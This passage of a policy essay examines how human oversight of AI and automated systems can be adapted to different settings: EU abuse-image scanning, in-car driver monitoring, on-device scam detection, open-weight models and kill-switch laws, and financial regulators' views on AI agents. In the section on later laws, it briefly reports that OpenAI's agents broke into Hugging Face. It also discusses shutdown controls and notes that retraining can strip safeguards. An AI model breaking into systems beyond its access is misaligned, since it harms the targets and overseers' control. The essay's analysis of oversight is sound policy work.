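Reviewers can also repeat the software's mistake if they lack context, but giving them more context can mean a greater loss of privacy. In 2022, The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photo, and the company reported him to the police. The police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photos, then concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore his account. A reviewer might have understood the photo after reading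 the father's messages to the doctor, but those messages were private too.

Once reviewers confirm abuse material, all five companies report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US, which passes the reports to police forces. Most said they kept detected abuse material for up to 12 months. Each additional person who sees an image may also intrude on the child in it, who has a stronger claim to privacy than anyone else.

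The benefits of scanning are large but hard to measure. The Commission says that thousands of children were identified over the period and that scanning appears to contribute significantly to protecting children. But many countries couldn't separate cases that began with a company's report from other abuse cases. The Commission concluded that there wasn't enough data to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but it found no indication that it was disproportionate. Breyer is right that missing data can't justify a permanent law, but it can't show that the scanning is useless either.

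End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company's reviewers can't see it. But it also stops the company from detecting abuse in messages on its servers. Abuse reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. The US centre attributes part of a similar worldwide fall to encryption and to companies ending their detection work.

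### Where the scanning law stands

The exception lapsed for almost four months in 2026. On 26 March, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and it expired on 3 April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced they would keep scanning anyway, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reports. EU governments adopted a renewed exception on 24 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted Regulation extending the ePrivacy derogation for child sexual abuse detection*. The renewed exception runs until 3 April 2028 and doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

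The EU is still negotiating a permanent law. At least nine governments want companies to be able to search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches only of specific suspects, for known material and with a judge's prior approval. Under the governments' approach, a moderator would check alarms after software had scanned everyone's messages, while Parliament's would have a judge decide first whether the software may scan a particular person's messages. Requiring a judge's approval would protect far more innocent people, but it would miss abusers whom nobody suspects.

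In early December, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, told the Irish government that children would be at risk without a quick agreement, O’Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. Around the same time, nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

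Encryption was also in dispute again. The negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent law. But Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which was leading the talks for the governments, proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow companies to check messages on the phone before encryption. Critics consider such checks surveillance even if no person reads the messages. BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* reported on 9 December that the latest round of talks had ended without agreement, so the temporary exception still applies.

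### Cars that watch the driver

EU vehicle law shows that a safety system can monitor someone closely without sending the data to a reviewer. All new cars have needed a drowsiness warning system since July 2024 and a distraction warning system since July 2026. The distraction system typically uses a camera pointed at the driver's face. At 50 km/h or more, it must warn a driver who has looked down for about three and a half seconds, for example towards a phone.

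Article 6(3) of the EU's General Safety Regulation requires both systems to work as a closed loop. They may not continuously record, or keep data beyond what they need for their purpose. The data "shall not be accessible or made available to third parties at any time", and the system must delete it immediately after processing. In practice, the software estimates where the driver is looking, sounds a warning if needed and discards the images, so the manufacturer can't send them to contractors and an insurer can't obtain them.

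People still oversee the design. The manufacturer has to show that the system works before the car goes on sale, and an approval authority can examine the test results. This institutional oversight relies on tests with volunteers instead of the private journeys of millions of drivers.

The closed loop prevents the kind of misuse that has happened with footage from other car cameras. In 2023, Reuters reported that Tesla employees had shared videos from customers' cars with one another between 2019 and 2022, including one of a naked man approaching his car. Tesla had collected footage to train its driving software.

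But with a closed loop, if the camera often misreads drivers who wear thick glasses, the manufacturer will learn about it only from complaints or further tests. After a crash, investigators can't review footage of the driver's face, as they could in the Tempe case, where video from inside the car showed where the operator was looking. New cars in the EU do have a separate crash recorder that stores a few seconds of data about speed, braking and the safety systems, but it doesn't record where the driver was looking.

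### Privacy law also asks for human review

Supporters of oversight can reply that privacy law itself requires it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can obtain human intervention in some automated decisions about them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also wants meaningful human oversight of systems that significantly affect people's lives. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) counts human involvement among the safeguards against biased and mistaken decisions, but warns that simply adding a person is unlikely to prevent harm.

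This reply works well for a refused loan. The applicant has asked for the review, the bank already holds the application, and one employee can read it without showing it to anyone else. Most applicants would give up that much privacy for a chance to correct a mistake. The GDPR also limits what the employee may see by requiring organisations to use only the personal data they need for a purpose.

It works less well for routine review of everyone's interactions. The EDPS puts most weight on real-time oversight, before an output takes effect, when the person affected hasn't asked for help and may not know a decision is coming. But one of its examples shows how to limit the exposure. A system that assesses welfare claims would pass a case to an official when, for instance, the claimant's declared income conflicts with other records. Officials would read only the unclear files.

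Privacy law doesn't support Google's objection as a general rule, but it doesn't require a reviewer to read everything. The case for human review is strongest when the decision matters to the person it affects and the organisation already needs the data, and weakest when a company would have to collect private material only for a reviewer to see.

### Showing reviewers less

A company can reduce exposure by reviewing a case only when a user asks. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, but if someone reports a contact, it receives up to five of the contact's recent messages. The contact hasn't agreed to this, so even review on request can expose another person.

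Review on request also misses errors that nobody reports, like most of the wrongly removed posts in the earlier example. According to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, Parliament's earlier position on the temporary exception took a similar approach, letting companies scan for grooming or new abuse images only after a specific report from a user, a trusted organisation or an authority. That rule could miss abuse by someone the child trusts, because the child may never report it.

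Redaction hides names, faces and other identifying details before the reviewer sees the material. Software usually does this, and it makes mistakes. If 20,000 of the 100,000 daily interactions in the first example contained a name and the software removed 99% of the names, reviewers would still see about 200 names a day. They might also recognise someone from a voice, a rare illness or the view from a window. Redaction can also hide some of the system's errors. For example, a reviewer who can't see applicants' nationalities can't tell whether the system is treating foreigners worse.

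A smaller sample often reduces accuracy less than people expect, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases sampled, not their share of the total. To measure an error rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a company needs about 9,500 randomly chosen interactions, whether it handles one million a day or ten million. If it repeated the check every month, reviewers would see 114,000 interactions a year instead of 36.5 million.

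Such a sample would almost certainly miss a rare but dangerous error. If the system gave life-threatening advice once in a million interactions, it would do so ten times a day, but a monthly sample of 9,500 would have only about a 1% chance of including a case. Even the daily sample of 100,000 would include one only about every ten days. A company would do better to have software search for dangerous advice and send reviewers the suspicious cases, as the scanning companies do. It would still need a small random sample to learn what the software misses.

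With aggregate analysis, staff see patterns instead of individual cases. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which an AI model summarises conversations, leaves out identifying details and groups similar conversations. Staff see only groups above a minimum size, so they might discover that many users receive bad tax advice but miss a single user who received fatal medical advice. Because an AI model writes the summaries, it may also overlook the same errors as the system it is checking.

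A company can even estimate an error rate without learning which users had an error. Suppose it asks each phone whether a feature failed that day. Half the phones, chosen at random, answer truthfully, and the others answer "yes" or "no" at random. If the true failure rate is 4%, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 50% = 27%

The company subtracts the 25 percentage points that come from random "yes" answers and doubles the remaining 2 to recover the 4%. A phone that answered "yes" has only an 11% chance of having failed, so the answer reveals little about its owner. With ten million phones, the estimate would usually be within 0.06 percentage points of the true rate. With 1,000 phones it could easily be five points out, so the method is poor at finding errors that affect a small group. Asking each phone the same question repeatedly reveals more about its owner, and the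 method can't count failures that the phone doesn't detect.

Secure computing environments come in two forms. In one, reviewers work on locked-down computers that prevent them from copying or sharing what they see. This makes leaks less likely, but the reviewers still see everything. In the other, special hardware keeps data encrypted except while approved software is processing it, so employees can't read it. The software can check for errors and release only totals. Users still have to trust the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break such protections.

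In 2024, Apple announced a service of the second kind, Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple designed it so that its staff can't see a request and the server deletes the request after answering. Apple can test the software and let outside researchers inspect it, but nobody at the company can look up the answer a particular user received. A user who wants a person to review a harmful answer has to supply a copy.

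## Systems that run on the user's own device

Scam Detection on Google's Pixel phones analyses a call as it happens and warns the user if the caller seems to be a fraudster. All the analysis takes place on the phone, so if the software wrongly flags a call from the user's bank, nobody at Google can look up what the caller said. Outside review would require collecting private calls.

Scam Detection on Android phones stays off until the user turns it on, according to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* adds that it then runs during calls that could be scams, but never during calls with the user's contacts. The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards to let the other person know the feature is on. On newer phones, a small language model called Gemini Nano looks for patterns common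 in fraud, such as a courier who wants payment in gift cards. If a scam seems likely, the phone vibrates, makes a sound and shows a warning. The user can then tap "Not a scam" or "End call".

Google (2024) promises that the phone doesn't store audio or a transcript of the conversation, or send either to Google or anyone else. This leaves open whether the phone sends counts, such as how many warnings it has shown.

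### What an outside overseer would need

Overseeing a system from outside usually requires a connection to it, readable logs, a way to stop it remotely, and someone whose job includes watching it. Scam Detection lacks most of these, and a model downloaded to a laptop may lack them all.

| What outside oversight needs | Chatbot on a company's server | Scam Detection for calls | Downloaded model on a laptop |
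|---|---|---|---|
| A connection | Always there | Needed for updates, not for analysing a call | Not needed after the download |
| Logs someone else can read | The company can keep them | No audio or transcript, even on the phone | Only if the user keeps and shares them |
| A remote stop | The company can switch off the service | Google can change the feature in an update but can't step into a call | None |
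| A named overseer | The company can appoint one | None | None at home, though an employer can appoint one |

### The user as overseer

Only the user can oversee Scam Detection during a call, and she has some advantages over a trained reviewer. She knows whether she was expecting the bank to call, and she can hang up and dial the number on her card. She also has full authority to decide what to do, since the phone only warns her.

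But a fraudster is trying to mislead her at the moment she needs to judge the warning. He might even tell her to expect a warning and ignore it. She also does not meet Gaube and colleagues' definition of an overseer, since nobody appointed or trained her.

The user can also correct false alarms more easily than missed scams. Suppose she receives 1,000 calls from unknown numbers, 20 of them scams, and the software detects 80% of the scams but also flags 1% of the genuine calls. She gets 16 correct warnings and about 10 false ones, which she can dismiss if she recognises the caller's business. She gets no warning about the other four scams, and may trust those callers more as a result. These rates are hypothetical, as Google's help page warns that the feature isn't 100% accurate but gives no error rates.

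The user's control doesn't help the caller either. If the software keeps flagging calls from a genuine charity, the charity may notice only that people hang up. It can't see the warning, learn the reason for it or appeal.

### What the EU AI Act requires of local systems

Scam Detection is available in five EU countries, but the AI Act probably doesn't class it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that consumer products can be high-risk, but that many smart home appliances are unlikely to qualify. Under the draft, a component whose failure causes "purely financial loss", the usual result of a missed scam, does not count as endangering people or property. The draft does count serious psychological trauma as harm to health, and someone who has lost their savings might well suffer it. Even then, the feature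 would be high-risk only if the phone also needed a third-party safety check before sale.

One of the draft's examples, a household gas appliance such as a boiler, better shows how the Act treats local systems. AI that makes the appliance burn gas more efficiently could be a safety component if a fault might produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion.

If the boiler's AI is high-risk, the manufacturer has to build oversight measures into the boiler, such as a clear alarm and a control that shuts off the gas safely. The people living in the house are private users with no oversight duties, so there is no deployer to carry out those measures.

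The rules on logs leave a larger gap. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically but doesn't have to send the record anywhere. Providers must keep logs, and give regulators access to them, only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the boiler stores its log in its own memory, the manufacturer may not control the log, and the household has no duty to keep it. This protects the residents' privacy, but investigators may find nothing after an accident. The Act also doesn't require the residents to report an accident, though it would require a business to do so.

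A professional who uses a local model has more duties. For example, a recruitment firm that runs a model on its own laptop to rank applicants will have a deployer's duties under Article 26 from December 2027. It will have to keep the logs because they are on its own laptop, whereas the supplier of an online service might hold some of them.

The firm may also become the provider. If it uses a general-purpose AI system for recruitment, changing the system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, Article 25 gives the firm the provider's duties, including designing the oversight measures. The original developer doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Choosing free, open-source software doesn't avoid these duties, because the Act's exemption for such software excludes high-risk systems. A small firm would struggle to meet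 all these duties. But a lawyer who uses the same model to summarise clients' contracts is probably not using a high-risk system, so Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't apply.

### Models that anyone can download

Google still has some control over Scam Detection because it supplies the phone's updates. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up even that control. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting the developer. Some of these models fit on a laptop, while companies run larger ones on their own servers.

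The developer can take the file off its website, but people who have already copied it can keep their copies and share them. A stop button in the software wouldn't help much, since someone who controls the computer can remove it or run the weights with other software. Users can also train the model further, which may remove its safeguards. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it is very difficult to monitor how people use such models and that released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

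### SB 1047's shutdown clause

California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most powerful AI models. An early version would have required developers who couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities to build in "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Companies running large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut models down in an emergency.

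Developers of open models objected that they couldn't comply. Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, pointed out that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month. He had an interest in the outcome as head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open models, but he was right that no developer could shut down files held by millions of people.

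The early clause covered copies in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which left it unclear whose copies counted. A June amendment replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models released under a standard licence that the developer granted to anyone without negotiation. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, Wiener said the clause applied only to models in the developer's possession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reassured open-source developers in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

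The final version, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a full shutdown more simply, as stopping the training of a covered model, along with any covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Before shutting a model down, the developer had to consider whether that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million of computing power to train, or expensive modified versions of them.

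The amendment made it possible for developers to comply but removed the shutdown duty from the copies hardest to control. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the clearer wording, which matched his reading of the earlier clause. But he argued that the exception for open models undermined the bill's safety purpose, because being open does not make a model safer if nobody has to shut it down.

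To make up for this, the bill would have required developers to test before release whether other people's modifications could make a model dangerous, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Brooks objected to these duties too, arguing that no developer could guarantee what a skilled attacker might do with an open model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

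### Later laws and proposals

California's next law on powerful models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It has no shutdown clause, but it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Wiener designed it to avoid burdening startups and researchers who use open models, according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. From January 2027, another California law prohibits websites where people download models from knowingly offering generative AI systems that don't label their output as the state requires. Websites can comply with this rule, but it doesn't cover copies that people already have.

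Proposals for an AI kill switch returned to Congress in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill concerns systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Such an order could work well against a model on one company's servers, but if the model's weights were already public, other people's copies would keep running even after the company obeyed.

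A Senate draft from September would instead let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a model before its release can work for both open and closed models. In June, Amodei called for the government to have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*), but nobody can reverse the release of open weights. Neither the House bill nor the Senate draft had become law by early December 2026.

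In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to limit open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones. Anthropic didn't sign. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Mandatory testing seems better than a shutdown duty that nobody can carry out, but a test in the US doesn't cover a model published abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons.

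Support for open models is also growing in Washington. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, arguing that developers who want a model they can run themselves increasingly start with a Chinese one. A licensing system could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing rules.

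### What users gain and lose

Running an AI system locally gives users privacy without requiring them to trust a company's promises about its servers. A lawyer can search confidential documents without sending them to a supplier, and a nurse can use a translation tool where there is no signal. Users also depend less on the supplier, because they can keep using a downloaded model they have tested, even if an online service would have closed, raised its price or changed its model. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, accepts that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

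The same independence hides misuse. A fraudster could buy a Pixel phone, call it repeatedly and change his script until the warnings stopped. Google wouldn't see the attempts, whereas a company running the detector on its own server might notice someone testing hundreds of similar scripts. With a powerful open model, the hidden activity could be a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. The companies' letter argues that broad access makes it easier to develop safeguards and helps defenders. Amodei doubts this, particularly in biology, where releasing a virus could be much faster than vaccinating a population. Neither side has shown that its view holds for every kind of risk.

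Local systems also produce fewer incident reports. If Scam Detection gives no warning while a man loses his savings, he may not think to report the software, and if he does, he has no recording to send.

Repairs also take longer on users' devices than on a company's own server, where the company can correct a model for everyone at once. If ten million phones need an update, and half of those still without it install it each week, 625,000 will still be running the faulty version after four weeks. Old copies of a downloaded model may never disappear.

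### Whittaker's objection to on-device scanning

When Google demonstrated the call-scanning feature in May 2024, Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, called it "incredibly dangerous". She argued that software that detects fraud on the phone prepares the way for software that detects other things. She warns in *Google’s call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn* that it is "a short step" to detecting people who seek reproductive care or plan to blow the whistle on their employer. The cryptographer Matthew Green predicted in the same article that AI models would one day check people's calls and texts and report illegal behaviour. A Privacy Forum post, *More on Google listening to phone calls*, adds that courts and governments could order Google to listen for other words and notify them.

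Nadim (2024), in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI*, replied that the danger is in reporting people to others, not in analysing data on their own device. He had campaigned against Apple's 2021 plan to scan users' photos for child sexual abuse material because Apple designed that system to report matches. Google's feature warns only the user. Nadim also noted that spam filters have scanned people's email on their own computers for decades, and that the critics had no evidence that Google planned to repurpose the feature.

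Nadim is right about the feature as Google describes it, and a user who wants protection from fraud has good reason to turn it on. But Whittaker's argument is about what could come later. Once phones routinely analyse calls, an update could add new patterns to look for or send the results elsewhere, and few users would be able to tell. The EU's talks on child abuse material have included a dispute over checking messages on the phone before encryption, which suggests that this risk isn't pure speculation, although those proposals didn't grow out of Google's feature.

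Privacy therefore depends less on whether a feature runs on the device than on who receives the result and whether the owner can turn the feature off. A phone could also be used against its owner without sending any data, for example by blocking certain calls. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by allowing scam-detection results to be used only to warn the user, much as EU law keeps data from driver-monitoring cameras inside the car.

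### Oversight that works offline

A provider can give the owner a stop control on the device. For example, users can turn off Scam Detection for a single call or for all calls without asking Google. A stop control on a boiler would also have to leave the burner in a safe state. Some medical implants need tighter limits on who can switch them off.

The owner can also hold the log. A phone could record the time of each warning, the software version and the button the user pressed, without recording the call. A fraud victim could then show a bank or a regulator that no warning had appeared. Even this short log could expose someone whose abusive partner knows the passcode, so the owner should be able to delete it.

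Users can choose to send reports, as they already do with Scam Detection for text messages, which is on by default for conversations with people outside the user's contacts. If a user reports a conversation, Google and the phone carriers receive the sender's details and recent messages. For calls, users can send feedback through a menu, but they have to describe what happened from memory.

Testing before release can find some of the errors that users miss. An independent laboratory could buy the phone and play it 400 staged scam calls, enough to measure the catch rate to within about five percentage points. With 1,500 ordinary calls, it could measure a false-alarm rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point. Testing is easier in one respect when the system runs on the phone, because the laboratory can test exactly the version that customers use. In 2025, Google paid the cybersecurity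 company Leviathan to compare fraud protection on four phones, and the Pixel ranked first. But the comparison used features that were on by default, so it presumably left out Scam Detection for calls.

A provider can then release the system in stages. Google began with English-speaking beta testers in the US, found that Gemini Nano performed better than its smaller models, and extended the beta to more owners of newer Pixels. The feature now works in 13 countries and, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, is reaching Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the US. Staged release depends on users reporting faults. If an update goes to 100,000 phones and a fault affects one in 10,000, ten users will experience it. If only one user in ten reports problems, the provider may receive a single complaint before sending the update to everyone else.

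If a released system has a serious fault, the provider can recall it. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system, which a phone maker could do with an update. The power to disable every copy also gives the provider the control that some people chose a local system to avoid, so the law could limit its use to serious safety faults and require the provider to tell the owner why. The developer of a downloaded model can only take down its own copy, publish a warning and offer a corrected version, so each user decides whether to stop using the faulty one.

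## How to fit the requirement to the setting

A rule that gives a rejected loan applicant a human reviewer makes no sense for a phone that analyses calls without recording them. Researchers, regulators and companies have proposed several ways to decide what kind of oversight a system needs.

### Justifying the system before using it

Green would shift the main check from individual decisions to the choice to adopt the system. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, a government agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

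The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm becomes. Green puts police facial recognition in that group. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests. If a decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm has passed such tests, Green would let the algorithm make most of the decisions, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, only people should decide. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

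These experiments would start with members of the public, because such studies are quick, and then move to the officials who would use the system. The public review stage has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council must discuss their reports at an open meeting.

Green's reasoning also implies that if a system is too unreliable to use without a reviewer, legislators need evidence that the reviewer makes it reliable enough. Green criticises Wisconsin's Supreme Court for skipping this step. The court let judges see software's predictions about defendants only if the predictions didn't alter the judges' decisions, a condition that would make the predictions useless.

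Robodebt might have failed at the written stage, because the department would have had to defend income averaging in public. But officials who left averaging out of their proposal to Cabinet might have left it out of a public report too. Green's proposal also covers only governments. An elected body such as a council can debate one facial recognition system, but not every update to every phone. The need for judgment and the quality of the algorithm also don't settle what to do when there is no time for human review, or when the reviewer would have to read private messages.

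### What the overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues list five conditions for an overseer to succeed. The overseer must have the relevant information, notice the warning signs in it, interpret them correctly, and be able and willing to act. There must also be an available action that would reduce the risk without unacceptable drawbacks.

Gaube and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical hiring system that scores recorded interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager gets a warning about poor sound or an unreliable transcript and can ignore the score. But the manager sees one applicant at a time, so a technician watches for differences between groups, and compliance officers judge whether a difference is unfair. The example exposed a risk that two official overseers would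 each leave the job to the other.

The five conditions are good for finding gaps like this, but they don't specify what level of oversight is sufficient. They also work best when the organisation wants its overseers to succeed. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) deals more directly with organisations that don't. It warns against assumptions such as that a system will hand over to a person when it reaches its limits, or that overseers with formal authority can exercise that authority.

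From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Officially, advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An inspector who read only the rules would have thought a person was in charge of every case.

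The EDPS recommends outside audits, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and regular checks on whether overseers are paying attention. Some security staff who screen X-ray images already have such checks as part of their daily work, similar to the planted-error test in the coding agent study. Software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one.

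The EDPS also suggests a second reviewer for critical decisions, but a law would need to specify whether either reviewer can overrule the system alone or both must agree. For example, two reviewers working independently might each catch 40% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. If either can overrule the system, together they catch 64% of errors but wrongly override about 4% of correct outputs. If both must agree, they wrongly override only 0.04% of correct outputs but catch just 16% of errors. Letting either reviewer overrule suits a poor system with dangerous errors, while requiring agreement suits an accurate one.

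*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) proposes three tests for human oversight: controllability, authority and contestability. Controllability means the reviewer has enough information and time to change what the system does. Authority means the reviewer has real permission to disagree with it. Contestability means the person affected knows that AI was involved, understands enough to challenge it and has somewhere effective to take the challenge. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but wrote in a personal capacity.

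Contestability is the most important addition. A job centre could meet all five of Gaube and colleagues' conditions without telling an unemployed person that an algorithm had sorted them. But the test suits decisions about individuals much better than physical actions, because nobody can contest an emergency brake before it acts.

### Making a senior person responsible

Financial regulators are moving away from the idea of a person in every decision. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, suggested that overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The next month Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that relying on a human in the loop for all of an AI agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers,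 2026). She also signalled that agents might need their own rules, although the Bank had for years considered existing ones sufficient.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published 12 recommended practices in June. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the FSB is concerned that people can't practically monitor AI agents' decisions in real time as agents become more widely used. It therefore suggests that banks use AI to monitor AI, as The Asian Banker reports in *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

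The UK already has a way to hold people accountable without involving them in each decision. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), named managers answer for defined parts of a financial business. *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* (Finn, Stringer and Nakvi) explains that these managers don't have to do every task themselves, but they must be able to show that they took reasonable steps.

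Holding a senior manager accountable is a good answer to the moral crumple zone, because that manager can hire more reviewers, delay a launch or switch a system off. It helps the customer less, because a manager who answers for a million automated payments won't notice that one went to the wrong account. The customer still needs someone to complain to. It is also hard to judge whether a manager took reasonable steps if the bank has never measured how many errors its checks catch.

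### Comparing AI with the process it replaces

Industry groups want regulators to judge AI by the standards they apply to existing processes. GFMA, which represents banks and other financial companies, asked the FSB to state that replacing an existing process with AI doesn't automatically increase risk (GFMA, 2026). It opposes wording that could require human oversight for every use, and prefers automated alerts and independent tests for low-risk uses. CCIA's *Response to Call for Input*, written for a group of British regulators, applies a similar principle to AI agents, arguing that using an agent shouldn't change whether an activity is legal.

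Comparing an AI system with the process it replaces is fair in principle. A bank that replaces a careless manual check with a better automated one shouldn't face a heavier burden just because the new check uses AI. But someone has to choose what to compare, and an average can hide large differences between cases.

Suppose recruiters wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, whatever their first language. An employer replaces them with software that wrongly rejects 6% of suitable native speakers and 30% of suitable non-native speakers. If 50 of every 1,000 suitable applicants are non-native speakers, the software wrongly rejects 72 people where the recruiters rejected 100. It passes a comparison of total errors, but non-native speakers are three times as likely as before to be wrongly rejected.

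A random audit could easily miss this. A sample of 400 suitable applicants would include only about 20 non-native speakers. If the software had wrongly rejected six of them, the true error rate for that group could be from about 12% to 54%. The auditor would do better to select about 320 people from that group, which is enough to measure a 30% rate to within five percentage points. The EDPS also recommends samples that deliberately cover different groups.

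Software can also repeat one mistake in many places. If one prejudiced recruiter rejects an applicant, she can try another employer, but if ten employers use the same software, all ten may reject her for the same reason. A regulator who accepts the comparison should therefore ask how results vary between groups and how bad the worst errors are, and should also ask what else the old process gave people. Australia's earlier debt checks, for example, included contact with an official, and accuracy figures would not have shown that people had lost it.

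### Keeping flexible rules from becoming no rules

If a law requires only "appropriate" oversight, firms may end up having to do very little. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on general principles instead of AI-specific rules. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers to potentially serious harm, Ropes & Gray (2026) reports. The committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. The Bank rejected the criticism and said it was using simulations to study the risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Simulations may help the Bank, but a lender can't use them to work out how many refusals one employee can properly review in an hour.

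A flexible rule needs a strict default. For example, a law could require an official to review every benefit suspension before it takes effect, unless the agency proves that another arrangement protects people better. An agency that did no testing would have to follow the default. The rules Colorado adopted in November 2026 take a similar approach to hiring software. If a manager saw an applicant's score, the employer has to show that the score didn't materially influence the decision.

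Someone also has to check the proof. GFMA wants each firm to decide which uses are important enough for close oversight, and firms know their own business better than a regulator. But GFMA also complains that most of the large language models banks use come from companies that don't share their training data or testing methods, so even an honest bank may be unable to assess its own system properly. The alternative is to impose duties to deliver fair outcomes, but CCIA calls these "necessarily burdensome" and wants regulators to use them only for risks specific to a sector.

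The best remedy is probably an outside tester who chooses the test cases. The EDPS also draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux, who proposes rotating auditors so that they don't grow too close to the companies they check, and requiring organisations to publish tests of their human oversight. Approval should also expire, because a catch rate measured on last year's system may no longer apply. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that by 2024 the length of software task the latest AI models could complete was doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year.

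Another weakness of rules about results is that the regulator may learn of a failure only from its victims. Waiting for data on results is especially bad when the harm is rare and severe. To be 95% confident that a system causes a disaster in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 uses without a disaster. For such systems, the regulator has to rely on simulations, staged failures and limits on what the system can do. Rules about results work better for frequent mistakes that a company can repair, such as wrongly removed posts.

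### Seven questions for a rule-writer

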